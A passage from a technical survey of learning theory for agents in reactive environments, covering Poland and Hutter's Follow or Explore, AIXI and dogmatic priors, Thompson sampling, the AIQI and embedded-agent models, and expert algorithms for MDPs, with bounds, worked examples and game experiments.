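Stretches of a fixed length $L$ can bring useful results sooner, and the number of stretches needed can be linear in the number of experts. However, a fixed length leaves a permanent gap of up to $c/L^{\tau}$ in the guarantee. Against tit-for-tat, this gap is 0.03 points per round for stretches of 100 rounds.

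### Follow or Explore

Poland and Hutter's Follow or Explore also lengthens its stretches, but it grew out of bandit algorithms and can handle an infinite list of experts. In stretch $t$ it explores with probability $\gamma_t = t^{-1/4}$, choosing an expert at random in proportion to the prior weights. Otherwise it follows the perturbed leader, the expert with the smallest value of

$$\eta_t \hat L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i} - q_i,$$

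where $\hat L_i$ is the expert's estimated total loss so far, $w_i$ its prior weight, $q_i$ fresh random noise, and $\eta_t = t^{-3/4}$ the learning rate. After an exploratory stretch, the master divides the expert's loss by the probability of having explored with that expert, and adds the result to $\hat L_i$. It ignores what it observes in the other stretches, which is a simple way to keep the estimates unbiased.

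The total loss in a stretch can be as large as the number of steps in it, but the usual proofs assume a fixed limit on losses. Poland and Hutter found that the proof still works if the limit grows slowly enough, and they let stretch $t$ last $t^{1/16}$ steps, rounded down. The length first reaches two steps at stretch 65,536, three at about stretch 43 million and four at about stretch 4.3 billion.

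An earlier version by Poland and Hutter, for a finite list of equally weighted experts, sets the length of stretch $t$ to $t^{1/8}$ steps. The length reaches two steps at stretch 256 and four at stretch 65,536, after about 190,000 steps in total. For their simulations they chose $t^{0.24}$, which reaches four steps at stretch 323.

An infinite list of experts causes another difficulty because its weights must become arbitrarily small, and dividing by a tiny weight can make an estimate enormous. The master therefore uses an expert of weight $w$ only from stretch $w^{-16}$ on, which is stretch 65,536 for a weight of ½ and stretch $10^{16}$ for a weight of 1/10. At any time only finitely many experts are active, and in stretch $t$ each has a weight of at least $t^{-1/16}$.

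Until an expert enters, the master assigns it the largest estimated loss any active expert could have received. New experts therefore start with a very bad record, which they have to make up for through later performance. Poland (2005), in *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits*, explains that if new experts started with no estimated loss, a bound relative to them might be difficult to prove.

### The chain of inequalities

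The proof relates the master's actual loss to the best expert's in six steps, each of which bounds how much one quantity can exceed another. Over $T$ stretches, the rates above give the following bounds, up to logarithmic factors.

| Comparison | Source of the difference | At most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Master's actual loss with its expected loss | Luck in the master's random choices | $T^{9/16}$ |
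| Master with a perturbed leader that never explores | Time spent exploring | $T^{13/16}$ |
| Leader's true loss with its estimated loss | None on average | 0 |
| Leader with one that already knows the current estimate | Overreaction to single estimates | $T^{3/4}$ |
| That imaginary leader with the best expert, by estimated loss | Noise and prior weight | $T^{3/4}\ln(1/w)$ |
| Best expert's estimated loss with its true loss | Luck in the estimates, and late entry | $T^{7/8} + (1/w)^{22}$ |

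The comparisons in the fourth and fifth rows are the same as in the full-information proof for the perturbed leader, except that they use estimated losses. The exploration and learning rates are a compromise among the rows. More exploration would increase the second row but reduce the fourth and sixth, because the estimates would be less extreme. A higher learning rate would reduce the fifth row but increase the fourth. With the published rates, the master explores in 10% of stretches around the 10,000th and about 3% around the millionth.

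The exponent 22 arises because an expert of weight $w$ enters only after $w^{-16}$ stretches, and its estimated loss in one of them can be as large as about $w^{-6}$. Of the six factors of $1/w$ in this loss, one comes from the length of the stretch, four from the exploration rate and one from dividing by the weight. If all stretches last one step, the same calculation with an entry time of $w^{-8}$ gives the exponent 11 in the bandit bound.

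Apart from that fixed amount, the largest term is $T^{7/8}$. Poland and Hutter convert it, with some rounding, into an average excess loss of order $T^{-1/10}$ per step, where $T$ now counts steps. Ignoring constants, bringing the excess down to 0.1 takes $10^{10}$ steps, compared with 100 for prediction, where the rate is $T^{-1/2}$. Bringing it down to 0.01 takes $10^{20}$ steps, compared with 10,000. Poland and Hutter also prove that, with probability one, the average excess over each expert is at most zero in the limit.

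### A faster rate

The sixth row is the largest, and Poland showed that the proof does not need it. Poland and Hutter had needed it because an adaptive adversary responds to the master's earlier picks, while the perturbed-leader analysis assumes losses fixed in advance. Poland takes the record of losses and estimates from a finished game and imagines running a second algorithm on it. This algorithm draws its noise once and keeps it, while the real master draws new noise each round. In any single round, both choose each expert with the same probability, so their expected losses are equal. The adversary never responds to the second algorithm, since it is never actually played, so the analysis for fixed losses applies.

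The same argument with different settings gives an average excess loss that falls almost as fast as $T^{-1/3}$. Reaching an excess of 0.1 then takes about 1,000 steps instead of $10^{10}$, again ignoring constants. But as the rate approaches $T^{-1/3}$, the power of $1/w$ in the fixed term grows.

A master that learns only from exploration can't in general make its average regret per round shrink faster than $T^{-1/3}$, even if the environment doesn't react to its actions. It has the same problem as the factory that pays for laboratory tests, where total regret grows as $T^{2/3}$.

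For ordinary bandit problems with one-step stretches, Poland also analyzed a perturbed leader that uses every observation. With 16 experts and a million rounds, its regret bound is about 19,000, compared with 357,000 for the version that learns only from exploration. But it requires the probability of picking the expert it picked, which has no simple formula for a perturbed leader. Poland estimates this probability by repeating the random draw about $2t^2\ln(2\sqrt t)$ times in round $t$, which is 8.3 million times in round 1,000.

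EXP3 avoids this problem because it calculates its probabilities directly. Poland and Hutter point out that algorithms based on exponential weights also work with slowly growing losses, so EXP3 could be adapted to reactive environments in the same way if the list of experts is finite.

The average shortfall can shrink faster in a more favorable environment. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) studies a master that is given a set of policies for a reinforcement learning task, perhaps from earlier experience or from advisors. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret relative to the best of these policies is of order $\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall falls as $T^{-1/2}$. Neither the regret bound nor the computation depends on the number of states or actions, which makes the method attractive for large tasks where a few good policies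 are already known.

### Every program an expert

Since Follow or Explore accepts an infinite list of experts, it can use the universal list, in which each expert is a program and a program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$. To consult an expert, the master runs its program on the relevant input. If there are two actions to choose from, the first bit of the output is the recommendation. A program that never halts counts as recommending a default action. In the long run, the master's average loss is at most that of any computable strategy, under the same conditions as for a finite list.

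No computer can run this version exactly, because no general procedure can determine whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Poland and Hutter therefore suggest stopping each program after a number of operations that grows quickly, such as $2^t$ in stretch $t$. The master is then computable, and its guarantee covers all strategies that stay within the time limit. Solomonoff's predictor has no such simple remedy because it averages over infinitely many hypotheses at every step, whereas Follow or Explore runs only one program at a time from a finite active set.

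The computable version is still far from practical. A program of $\ell$ bits enters at stretch $2^{16\ell}$, or about $10^{48}$ for a ten-bit program. Poland and Hutter don't expect the algorithm to learn much faster in practice than its bounds suggest. Even after finding a good expert, it continues to explore bad ones in a fraction $t^{-1/4}$ of stretches. They consider this defensive behavior acceptable only if the list consists of good experts to begin with.

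### An expert in the master's situation

A master algorithm can compete with every computable strategy and still lose heavily, because the bound measures each expert's loss in the situation the master's own actions have created. In the environment described earlier, which Poland and Hutter call "unfair", all losses are 0 as long as the agent repeats its first action, and 1 forever after it switches. If the master plays action 0 twice and then tries action 1, it loses 1 per round from the fourth round on, or 9,997 over 10,000 rounds.

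Following either expert throughout would have lost nothing, so the master's policy regret is 9,997. But Follow or Explore's bound compares the master, in each stretch, with an expert that takes control after the same history. In the unfair environment, that expert also loses 1 per round once the master has switched, so the regret in the bound is zero. The Strategic Experts Algorithm's first theorem has the same limitation, because it covers only what experts earned after the algorithm's earlier actions.

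Follow or Explore's measure amounts to external regret with each stretch treated as a single round. It includes how the environment responds to an expert within a stretch, which is enough to show the advantage of cooperating with tit-for-tat. It omits how the environment would have responded to that expert in earlier stretches, so a low value doesn't imply low policy regret. No master could achieve low policy regret in the unfair environment without luck or prior knowledge. A master that never tries the other action will fail in an environment where that action is better and switching is harmless.

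The two comparisons agree in the long run if the best expert can undo the effects of the past quickly. Poland and Hutter prove this for Markov decision processes, including those where the agent sees only part of the state. If some computable strategy can always reach an optimal sequence of states within a fixed number of steps, Follow or Explore's long-run average reward is optimal. Against tit-for-tat, one round is enough to reach such a sequence. As the trials get longer, the few steps an expert needs to recover make up a smaller share of each trial.

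If the repair takes longer the later it begins, the stretches may never be long enough to complete it. Poland and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can either pray or curse. The agent starts in heaven, where it has no loss, but cursing sends it to hell, where its loss is 1 in every step. If it is in hell at step $t$, it can return to heaven by praying for $t$ steps in a row. This environment is recoverable, but it isn't value-stable, because the loss during recovery grows in proportion to the time already elapsed.

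Suppose one expert always prays, the other always curses, and the master is in hell at step 10,000. The version of Follow or Explore for equally weighted experts explores about 420 times in the next 10,000 steps. About half of those trials go to the cursing expert, and any one of them interrupts the prayer. Poland and Hutter conclude that the algorithm almost surely ends up in hell for good. Its regret bound still holds because neither expert could escape within a single stretch.

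In 2005 Poland called it a major open problem to find better algorithms and bounds for the stronger comparison, which measures the learner against what the best strategy would have achieved by itself. Arora and colleagues later proved that no algorithm can succeed by this measure against every adaptive adversary, leaving open which restrictions make success possible.

Enlarging the set of strategies can also make the computation infeasible. Liu and colleagues discuss *Response Regret*, a measure Zinkevich proposed in 2005 that allows strategies to depend on the whole history of play. It is mathematically convenient to minimize, but the learner has to store a separate choice for every possible history. A game between two players with two actions each has more than a million possible histories after ten rounds. A master algorithm with a short list of experts needs to store only a few numbers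 for each expert.

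## Bayesian agents and how they compare with master algorithms

A master algorithm looks for the expert that gets the most reward and does not model the environment. A Bayesian agent instead keeps a list of possible environments, weights each one by how well it has predicted the observations so far, and plans its actions with the weighted average. It can find a policy that nobody supplied as an expert, but its guarantees assume that the true environment is on the list.

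### Planning with a mixture

The Bayes mixture looks much as it did for sequence prediction, except that every hypothesis $\nu$ now takes the agent's actions as input:

$$\xi(x_1 \dots x_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x_1 \dots x_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n).$$

Each observation $x_t$ includes a reward $r_t$. The agent AI$\xi$ takes the lookahead formula for a known environment and puts $\xi$ in place of the unknown $\mu$:

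$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \cdots \max_{a_n} \sum_{x_n} (r_t + \cdots + r_n)\; \xi(x_t \dots x_n \mid \text{history},\, a_t \dots a_n).$$

AIXI is the Bayesian agent whose list contains all computable environments. In its formula, $\xi(x_1 \dots x_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n)$ is the sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over every program $p$ that outputs $x_1 \dots x_n$ when it receives the actions $a_1 \dots a_n$, where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits.

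A passive predictor can be greedy because its guesses don't affect what it will see. An agent has to look ahead even when its actions affect only what it learns. Suppose the left of two slot machines always pays 0.5, while the right one either always pays 1 or never pays, and the agent gives the first possibility a weight of 40%. With one round to play, the left machine is better because it pays 0.5, while the right pays 0.4 on average. With two rounds, staying on the left earns 1. Trying the right machine first earns 2 with probability 40%. Otherwise the agent gets 0, switches to the left machine and earns 0.5, so the average is 1.1.

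The formula finds this plan because the weights change along each branch of the calculation. After an imagined payment of 1, the agent is certain that the right machine is good. Poland and Hutter point out that common learning methods leave out this change, so they produce greedy policies and need random exploration to compensate.

### Actions the agent never tries

Suppose the agent gives the good possibility a weight of only 1%. Trying the right-hand machine is then worthwhile only if the agent has at least 100 rounds to play. An agent that always plans 50 rounds ahead plays the left-hand machine forever, even if the right-hand one would have paid 1 every time.

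More experience doesn't help this agent, because it only ever plays the left machine. Under both hypotheses that machine pays 0.5, so each payment leaves the weights at 1% and 99%. The agent's predictions about the other machine therefore stay wrong, even though it predicts the left machine perfectly.

For a Bayesian agent in a reactive environment, dominance still holds whatever policy the agent follows, so the total expected error in predicting its observations has the same bound as for Solomonoff's predictor. But the bound covers only observations that follow the actions the agent takes. As Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, AIXI therefore learns to predict the value of its own policy, but in general not the value of other policies.

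### If any policy can succeed, the mixture policy can

Hutter proved in 2002 that this problem does not arise if some policy is self-optimizing for the list of environments. In that case, the policy that maximizes expected reward under the mixture is self-optimizing too.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $V_\nu^\pi$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ over $m$ steps, and $V_\nu^*$ the highest possible value. The value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the environments, and the mixture policy $\pi^\xi$ maximizes this average. Its weighted average shortfall is therefore no larger than that of any other policy $\tilde\pi$. No shortfall is negative, so the true environment's term can't exceed the whole sum:

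$$w_\mu\,(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi^\xi}) \le \sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi^\xi}) \le \sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}).$$

If $\tilde\pi$ falls short by at most $\Delta$ in every environment, the mixture policy falls short by at most $\Delta/w_\mu$ in the true one.

The Bayesian agent's bound contains $1/w_\mu$, whereas the bound for passive prediction contains $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. For an environment with a 100-bit description, $1/w_\mu$ is about $10^{30}$ and $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ is about 69. So the Bayesian agent's guarantee has the same weakness as the master algorithms' guarantees under bandit feedback.

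Hutter's hand-built policy for ergodic Markov decision processes has an average shortfall of order $m^{-1/3}$ after $m$ steps, which is 0.01 after a million steps if we ignore constants. If the true process is on a finite list and has a weight of 1/1000, the theorem guarantees the same accuracy for the mixture policy only after $10^{15}$ steps, though the policy may learn much faster than that.

The theorem also requires a separate policy for each lifetime $m$. A second version, with discounted rewards, gives a single policy for all time, but Hutter can apply it to ergodic processes only with a planning horizon that grows without limit. Geometric discounting, a popular method that multiplies a reward's value by a constant for each step of delay, keeps the horizon fixed. An agent with a fixed horizon of 50 rounds never tries the right-hand slot machine, but an agent with a steadily growing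 horizon tries it once the horizon exceeds 100 rounds.

Whether a self-optimizing policy exists depends on the list of environments. One exists for any countable list of ergodic processes, and Ryabko and Hutter's value-stability is a broader sufficient condition. AIXI's list includes both versions of the two-door environment, so it has no self-optimizing policy and the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI.

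### A prior that frightens the agent

The choice of prior can determine how AIXI acts. For any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it.

They start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and add an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

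$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so their weights never change. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\nu$ keeps 91% of the weight. Deviating can therefore earn at most 0.09 per step on average, since $\nu$ predicts no reward and $\xi$, with the other 9%, predicts at most 1. If the agent expects $\pi$ to earn more than 0.1, it never deviates, so it never finds out that the punishment isn't real. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*.

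A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail even at sequence prediction. Suppose each correct guess of a bit earns 1, and the policy $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior earns an average of 1/3 per step, while guessing by coin toss would earn an average of 1/2. The environment is passive, but the agent doesn't know that, and the environments it considers possible include some that punish a change of guess. If it considered only the next reward, it would predict well, because later punishments would not affect its choice.

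For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. No such bound holds for AIXI, and requiring short translators between machines doesn't rule out dogmatic priors. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, programs for the original machine run on the dogmatic machine with only about 4 extra bits. The translator in the other direction is also short if $\pi$ is a simple policy such as "do nothing".

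The same paper weakens two other arguments for AIXI's optimality. One is Hutter's proof that the mixture policy, like Solomonoff's predictor, is Pareto optimal. But in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, some environment gives the first policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 once their actions differ, so no rival does at least as well in every environment.

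The second argument uses an intelligence measure by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure, but with a dogmatic prior it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the measure uses certain universal priors, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

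These results don't rule out Bayesian agents for narrower classes of environments. Leike and Hutter note that in ergodic Markov decision processes, the Bayesian policy becomes optimal whatever the history, provided the planning horizon grows without limit. For larger classes, they recommend adding exploration. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp has phases in which it maximizes the information it expects to gain, and its average shortfall tends to zero in every computable environment.

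### Thompson sampling

A simpler way to make a Bayesian agent explore is *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows that environment's optimal policy for a while, and then draws again.

With the two slot machines, each draw has a 1% chance of selecting the hypothesis that the right machine is good. The agent takes about 100 draws on average to try that machine, or about 5,000 rounds if it draws once every 50 rounds, and one try shows whether the machine is good. The agent overcomes a dogmatic prior in the same way, since it eventually draws an environment in which deviating is worthwhile, and a single unpunished deviation disproves the threat of punishment.

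*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling works for any countable list of environments that includes the true one. The agent keeps each sampled policy for one *effective horizon*, the number of steps that covers almost all of the remaining discount weight. Over time, the expected gap between its policy's value and the best value attainable from its current history tends to zero.

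In the proof, the weight of the true environment almost surely doesn't tend to zero. The agent therefore keeps following every policy that is optimal for a hypothesis whose weight doesn't tend to zero, and observes the consequences. Eventually, almost all the remaining weight is on environments where these policies have the same consequences as in the true one. The optimal policy for any of these environments is then nearly optimal in the true environment.

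The agent may still make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as their probability tends to zero. One of Leike and colleagues' examples uses a sequence of hypotheses, and under each hypothesis a better reward becomes available after some later step. The agent can't rule them all out in advance, so it keeps checking and loses some reward each time.

Exploring can also lose more reward than it gains. Suppose an agent knows which of 1,001 slot machines always pays 0.99. One of the other 1,000 pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. Over 1,000 rounds, a Bayesian planner stays with the known machine and earns 10 less than it would by always playing the best one. Thompson sampling searches for the best machine, which takes about 500 attempts on average even if it draws a new hypothesis in every round, so it earns about 500 less.

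The paper also bounds regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy for the true environment. Regret grows more slowly than time if the agent can always recover nearly all the lost value by switching to the optimal policy, whatever it did before. The horizon, the number of future steps that carry most of the remaining discount weight, must also grow more slowly than time. With one suitable discount function, 99% of the remaining weight falls within about 940 steps at step 10,000, and within about 9,200 steps at step one million. Like Ryabko and Hutter's theorems, the result gives no rate.

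### Optimal inside a trap

The convergence theorem needs no assumption about recovery, even in environments with traps, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current history. An agent that has gone through the bad door therefore counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this and say that asymptotic optimality "has to be taken with a grain of salt."

They also object that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, since any of them might contain treasure. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and has never pressed a red button, which would end all rewards. A large enough list of environments also includes one in which pressing the button brings a reward of 1 per step forever. The two environments look identical until the agent presses the button. To become optimal in the second, it must eventually press the button, so it will also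 press it in the first.

Leike and Hutter remark that BayesExp must take exploratory actions even when it knows they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, described earlier, avoids the button by giving up the goal of becoming optimal in every environment.

### Five games for two learners

Poland and Hutter tested both approaches on repeated games in which two players each choose between two actions. Three of the games are forms of cooperation and defection, with these rewards for the learner:

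| | Both defect | Only the learner defects | Only the learner cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Chicken | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch rabbits alone. In Chicken, two coauthors each hope the other will write the paper. Taking turns gives them the best joint result, an average of 2.5 each, but each would prefer to be the one who always defects. In Battle of the Sexes, a couple chooses between the theater and the pub. If they meet, the one who preferred that venue gets 4 and the other gets 2. If they miss each other, both get nothing. The fifth game is Matching Pennies, in which the winner gets 4 and the loser gets 0.

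Running the universal versions was infeasible, so both learners used small classes that use only the previous round. Follow or Explore had 16 deterministic experts, one for each of the $2^4$ tables that assign an action to each of the four possible outcomes of that round. Poland and Hutter mostly used a faster variant that learns from every stretch of rounds, not just the exploratory ones.

The Bayesian agent assumed that the opponent's next move depends only on both players' last moves, with unknown probabilities. With a uniform prior over these probabilities, its forecasts follow Laplace's rule of succession, applied separately to each pair of last moves.

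The agent planned 8 rounds ahead, then 7, and so on down to 2, before starting again at 8. This countdown let it finish a plan it had begun. It never planned only 1 round ahead, which would have made it greedy. With two actions and two possible replies per round, planning 8 rounds ahead means considering $4^8 = 65,536$ continuations. The agent also had to learn the payoffs. To encourage exploration, Poland and Hutter had it treat 16 as a possible payoff for any untried combination.

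Games with Follow or Explore lasted 20,000 rounds, while 100 were usually enough for the Bayesian agent. When a player was random, the game was repeated ten times and the results were usually averaged. The opponents included variants of tit-for-tat that cooperate only after the other player has cooperated two or three times in a row. In Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, a "stubborn" opponent gave way only after the learner had played the learner's preferred action three times in a row.

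| Game and opponent | Bayesian agent | Follow or Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, three tit-for-tat | Never learns to cooperate | Learns to cooperate |
| Stag Hunt, two tit-for-tat | Learns to cooperate only with depth 9 | Learns to cooperate |
| Stag Hunt, three tit-for-tat | Doesn't learn to cooperate | Learns to cooperate |
| Chicken, stubborn | Gives in | Gets its way |
| Battle of the Sexes, stubborn | Gives in | Gets its way |
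| Matching Pennies, alternating | Exploits the pattern | Exploits the pattern |

In easier cases the Bayesian agent succeeded and was much faster. It soon learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and two tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and to defect against an opponent that moved at random. In Chicken, it prevailed against a less stubborn opponent that gave in after two defections. In Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, both learners adapted to opponents that alternated their moves.

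The Bayesian agent fails against three tit-for-tat because cooperation is rewarded only after three cooperative moves in a row. Poland and Hutter explain that the agent must find this sequence in its planning tree, where the sequence's probability shrinks exponentially with its length. To outweigh that low probability, the part of the tree beyond the third move must contain a great deal of imagined reward, which requires an exponentially large tree. Each failed attempt makes the sequence harder to find, since Laplace's rule lowers the forecast of cooperation from ½ to ⅓ and then ¼.

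Stag Hunt is harder still because mutual defection already yields 2, so the agent has less reason to try anything else. A version of the agent that always planned the same number of rounds ahead failed against two tit-for-tat, even when it planned 9 rounds ahead. It might decide to explore in one round and then abandon the plan in the next because its horizon had moved one round further on.

Follow or Explore doesn't need to predict that cooperation will be beneficial, because it tries a cooperative expert for several rounds. This makes learning slow. In Stag Hunt, the original version needed 100,000 rounds to reach the average that the faster variant reached in 20,000.

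The comparison is uneven. Follow or Explore had a good expert available against three tit-for-tat, because its list of 16 experts includes "always cooperate", which is nearly the best policy against that opponent. The Bayesian agent's list doesn't include three tit-for-tat, only random opponents that resemble it, so the agent had to plan with a model that was at best approximately right. The experiments test only small versions of the two methods, but they suggest how larger versions might behave.

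### When the learners played each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Bayesian agent and Follow or Explore tended to settle on mutual defection. In Stag Hunt, they learned to cooperate in almost half of the runs. Two copies of Follow or Explore playing each other had similar results in both games.

Learning fast was an advantage when one player could force its preferred outcome on the other. Follow or Explore plays almost at random at first, so in Chicken the Bayesian agent quickly learned to defect. Follow or Explore then learned that cooperating was the best reply. In a minority of runs, Follow or Explore happened to defect often enough early on to reverse the roles. In Battle of the Sexes, the Bayesian agent always got its preferred outcome. In Matching Pennies, it won slightly more at the beginning, but the results then evened out.

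The same fast learning made the Bayesian agent give in to stubborn opponents that Follow or Explore outlasted. Poland and Hutter conclude that the better strategy, fast learning or thorough exploration, may depend on the opponent.

Two identical Bayesian agents faced the same situation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, so they made the same move in every round and never saw how the opponent would respond when their moves differed. Giving one of them a different planning depth broke the symmetry. In Chicken, the agent with depth 9 then dominated the one with depth 8, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma neither learned to cooperate. In Battle of the Sexes, the two agents learned to take turns without this change.

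### An agent that predicts its own rewards

A planning agent needs a model of the environment and a search tree that grows exponentially with depth. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that uses neither. For each available action, AIQI predicts the *return*, which is the discounted sum of its rewards over the next $H$ steps. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks one at random.

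AIQI makes these predictions with a Bayes mixture over hypotheses about returns rather than observations. The agent learns the return of an action only $H$ steps later, so Kim and Lee use $N$ separate mixtures in rotation, with $N$ at least $H$. By the time a mixture is used again, the return it last predicted is known.

Their main theorem is that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the agent's settings can be chosen so that, with probability one, the value of its policy eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable from its current history. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, it is enough to sum rewards over 66 steps, round the returns to multiples of 0.001, rotate among 104 mixtures and explore in 0.1% of steps. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can have such a guarantee for $\varepsilon$ below ¼.

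The improvement comes from exploration that never stops, so the objection about traps applies here too. AIQI eventually takes any fatal action that stays available, and the theorem still holds for it afterward.

The theorem also requires a *grain of truth*, meaning the mixtures must give positive weight to the true distribution of returns. That distribution depends on the agent's later actions, which depend on the mixtures. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a *reflective oracle*, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

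Hutter's discounted theorem for the Bayesian planner holds even if someone else chose all the past actions, whereas AIQI can learn the wrong lesson from another agent's behavior. Kim and Lee prove this with a game played in episodes of $H$ moves. An episode gives a reward of 1 if every move is action 1, 0 if the player starts with action 1 but later departs from it, and a small amount, such as 0.2, if the first move is anything else.

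Suppose the previous player started with action 1 but completed the sequence only 10% of the time. AIQI then predicts a final reward of 0.1 for starting with action 1 and 0.2 for starting with anything else, so it avoids the best opening. These predictions are correct for the previous player, but AIQI itself could complete the sequence every time, as a planner with a correct model of the game would immediately calculate.

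Kim and Lee apply the same proof method to Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that models the environment and predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. With a little random exploration added, Self-AIXI also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The proof avoids some questionable assumptions in the original but still requires a grain of truth.

### Agents that include themselves in the model

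A grain of truth is hardest to obtain when the environment contains other learners. AIXI's list contains only computable environments, but AIXI is incomputable, so an environment with a second AIXI isn't on the list. Each agent's predictions about the other may then never converge. Adding the missing environment to the first agent's list changes that agent's behavior, which changes the environment that the second agent's list must contain, and so on.

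*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops the separation between agent and environment for this reason. Its *embedded agents* have hypotheses about whole universes, and each hypothesis predicts the agent's own actions as well as its observations. The agent therefore treats its actions as evidence. After it acts, hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight, and this can change its forecast of what others will do.

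Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma considers two universes equally likely. In the first, it and its opponent each cooperate with probability 90%, and in the second, with probability 10%. The opponent's overall probability of cooperating is then 50%, so an agent that treats its own move as uninformative expects 1.5 points from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting. An embedded agent treats its move as evidence about which universe it is in. If it cooperates, the first universe becomes nine times as likely as the second, and the probability that the opponent cooperates rises to 82%. If it defects, that probability falls to 18%. The embedded agent therefore expects 2.46 points from cooperating and 1.54 from defecting, and it cooperates.

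This is *evidential decision theory*, which favors the action that would be the best news. *Causal decision theory*, which Meulemans and colleagues describe as more orthodox, counts only what an action causes. It favors defecting, because cooperating doesn't make the opponent cooperate. The two identical Bayesian agents in Poland and Hutter's Prisoner's Dilemma illustrate the disagreement. They always made the same move, so the only possible outcomes were 3 points each or 1 point each. But each agent modeled the opponent's current move as independent of its own, so neither could take into account that their moves would match.

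Meulemans and colleagues argue that a universal prior leads to such reasoning without any special assumption. A universe with two similar agents gets more weight than one with two unrelated agents because one program can describe both similar agents, which makes the universe's description shorter. To obtain a grain of truth, they use either a reflective oracle or a new idealized predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

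If every agent has a grain of truth, their play converges to what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent's policy is then nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs are accurate for the actions the agents take but may be wrong about actions nobody tries.

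## Strong guarantees when the dynamics are known or limited

A store manager knows how an order changes the stock and how demand varies, but not what prices and storage costs will be next month. Unlike the learners in earlier sections, she doesn't have to find out how the environment responds to her, so she can calculate what she would have earned under an ordering rule she never used. With this knowledge, expert methods again achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$, as in prediction. This is a form of policy regret, because she scores each rule on the stock levels it would have produced.

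### Known transitions and changing rewards

*Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2004) studies an MDP whose transition probabilities are fixed and known to the learner, while an adversary chooses a new reward function for every step. After each step the learner sees the whole function, including the rewards for states it wasn't in. The benchmark is the best fixed policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state.

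Hedge could treat every policy as an expert, but with 100 states and two actions it would need a weight for each of the $2^{100}$ policies, or about $10^{30}$ weights. The algorithm MDP-E instead runs a separate copy of Hedge in each state, with the actions as its experts, so it needs only 200 weights.

The copies would learn to be greedy if they received the immediate rewards. MDP-E therefore gives them long-run action values. Let $\bar r_t$ be the average reward that the current policy would earn in the long run if the reward function stayed at $r_t$. The value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

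$$Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) - \bar r_t + \mathbf{E}\big[Q_t(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the current policy takes there. Unrolled, this is the total by which the rewards would exceed the average if the agent took action $a$ once and then returned to its policy.

One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma against a noisy tit-for-tat opponent who announces each move in advance. The opponent copies the learner's last move 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The announced move is the state. Defecting earns the learner 1 point more right away but lowers the chance that the opponent cooperates in the next round from 90% to 10%. An announced cooperation is worth 3 points more to the learner than an announced defection, so defecting loses an average of 2.4 points later. The long-run value of cooperating is therefore 1.4 points higher than that of defecting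 in both states, and both copies of Hedge learn to cooperate.

Separate copies are enough because of an identity that holds for any policy $\pi'$ and the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\bar r_t(\pi') - \bar r_t(\pi_t) = \mathbf{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'}}\big[Q_t(s,\pi') - Q_t(s,\pi_t)\big].$$

Here $d_{\pi'}$ is the share of time that $\pi'$ spends in each state in the long run. These shares stay the same from step to step because the transitions do. The total regret against $\pi'$ is therefore an average of the copies' regrets, weighted by these shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them, however many states there are.

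### Slow policies and fast mixing

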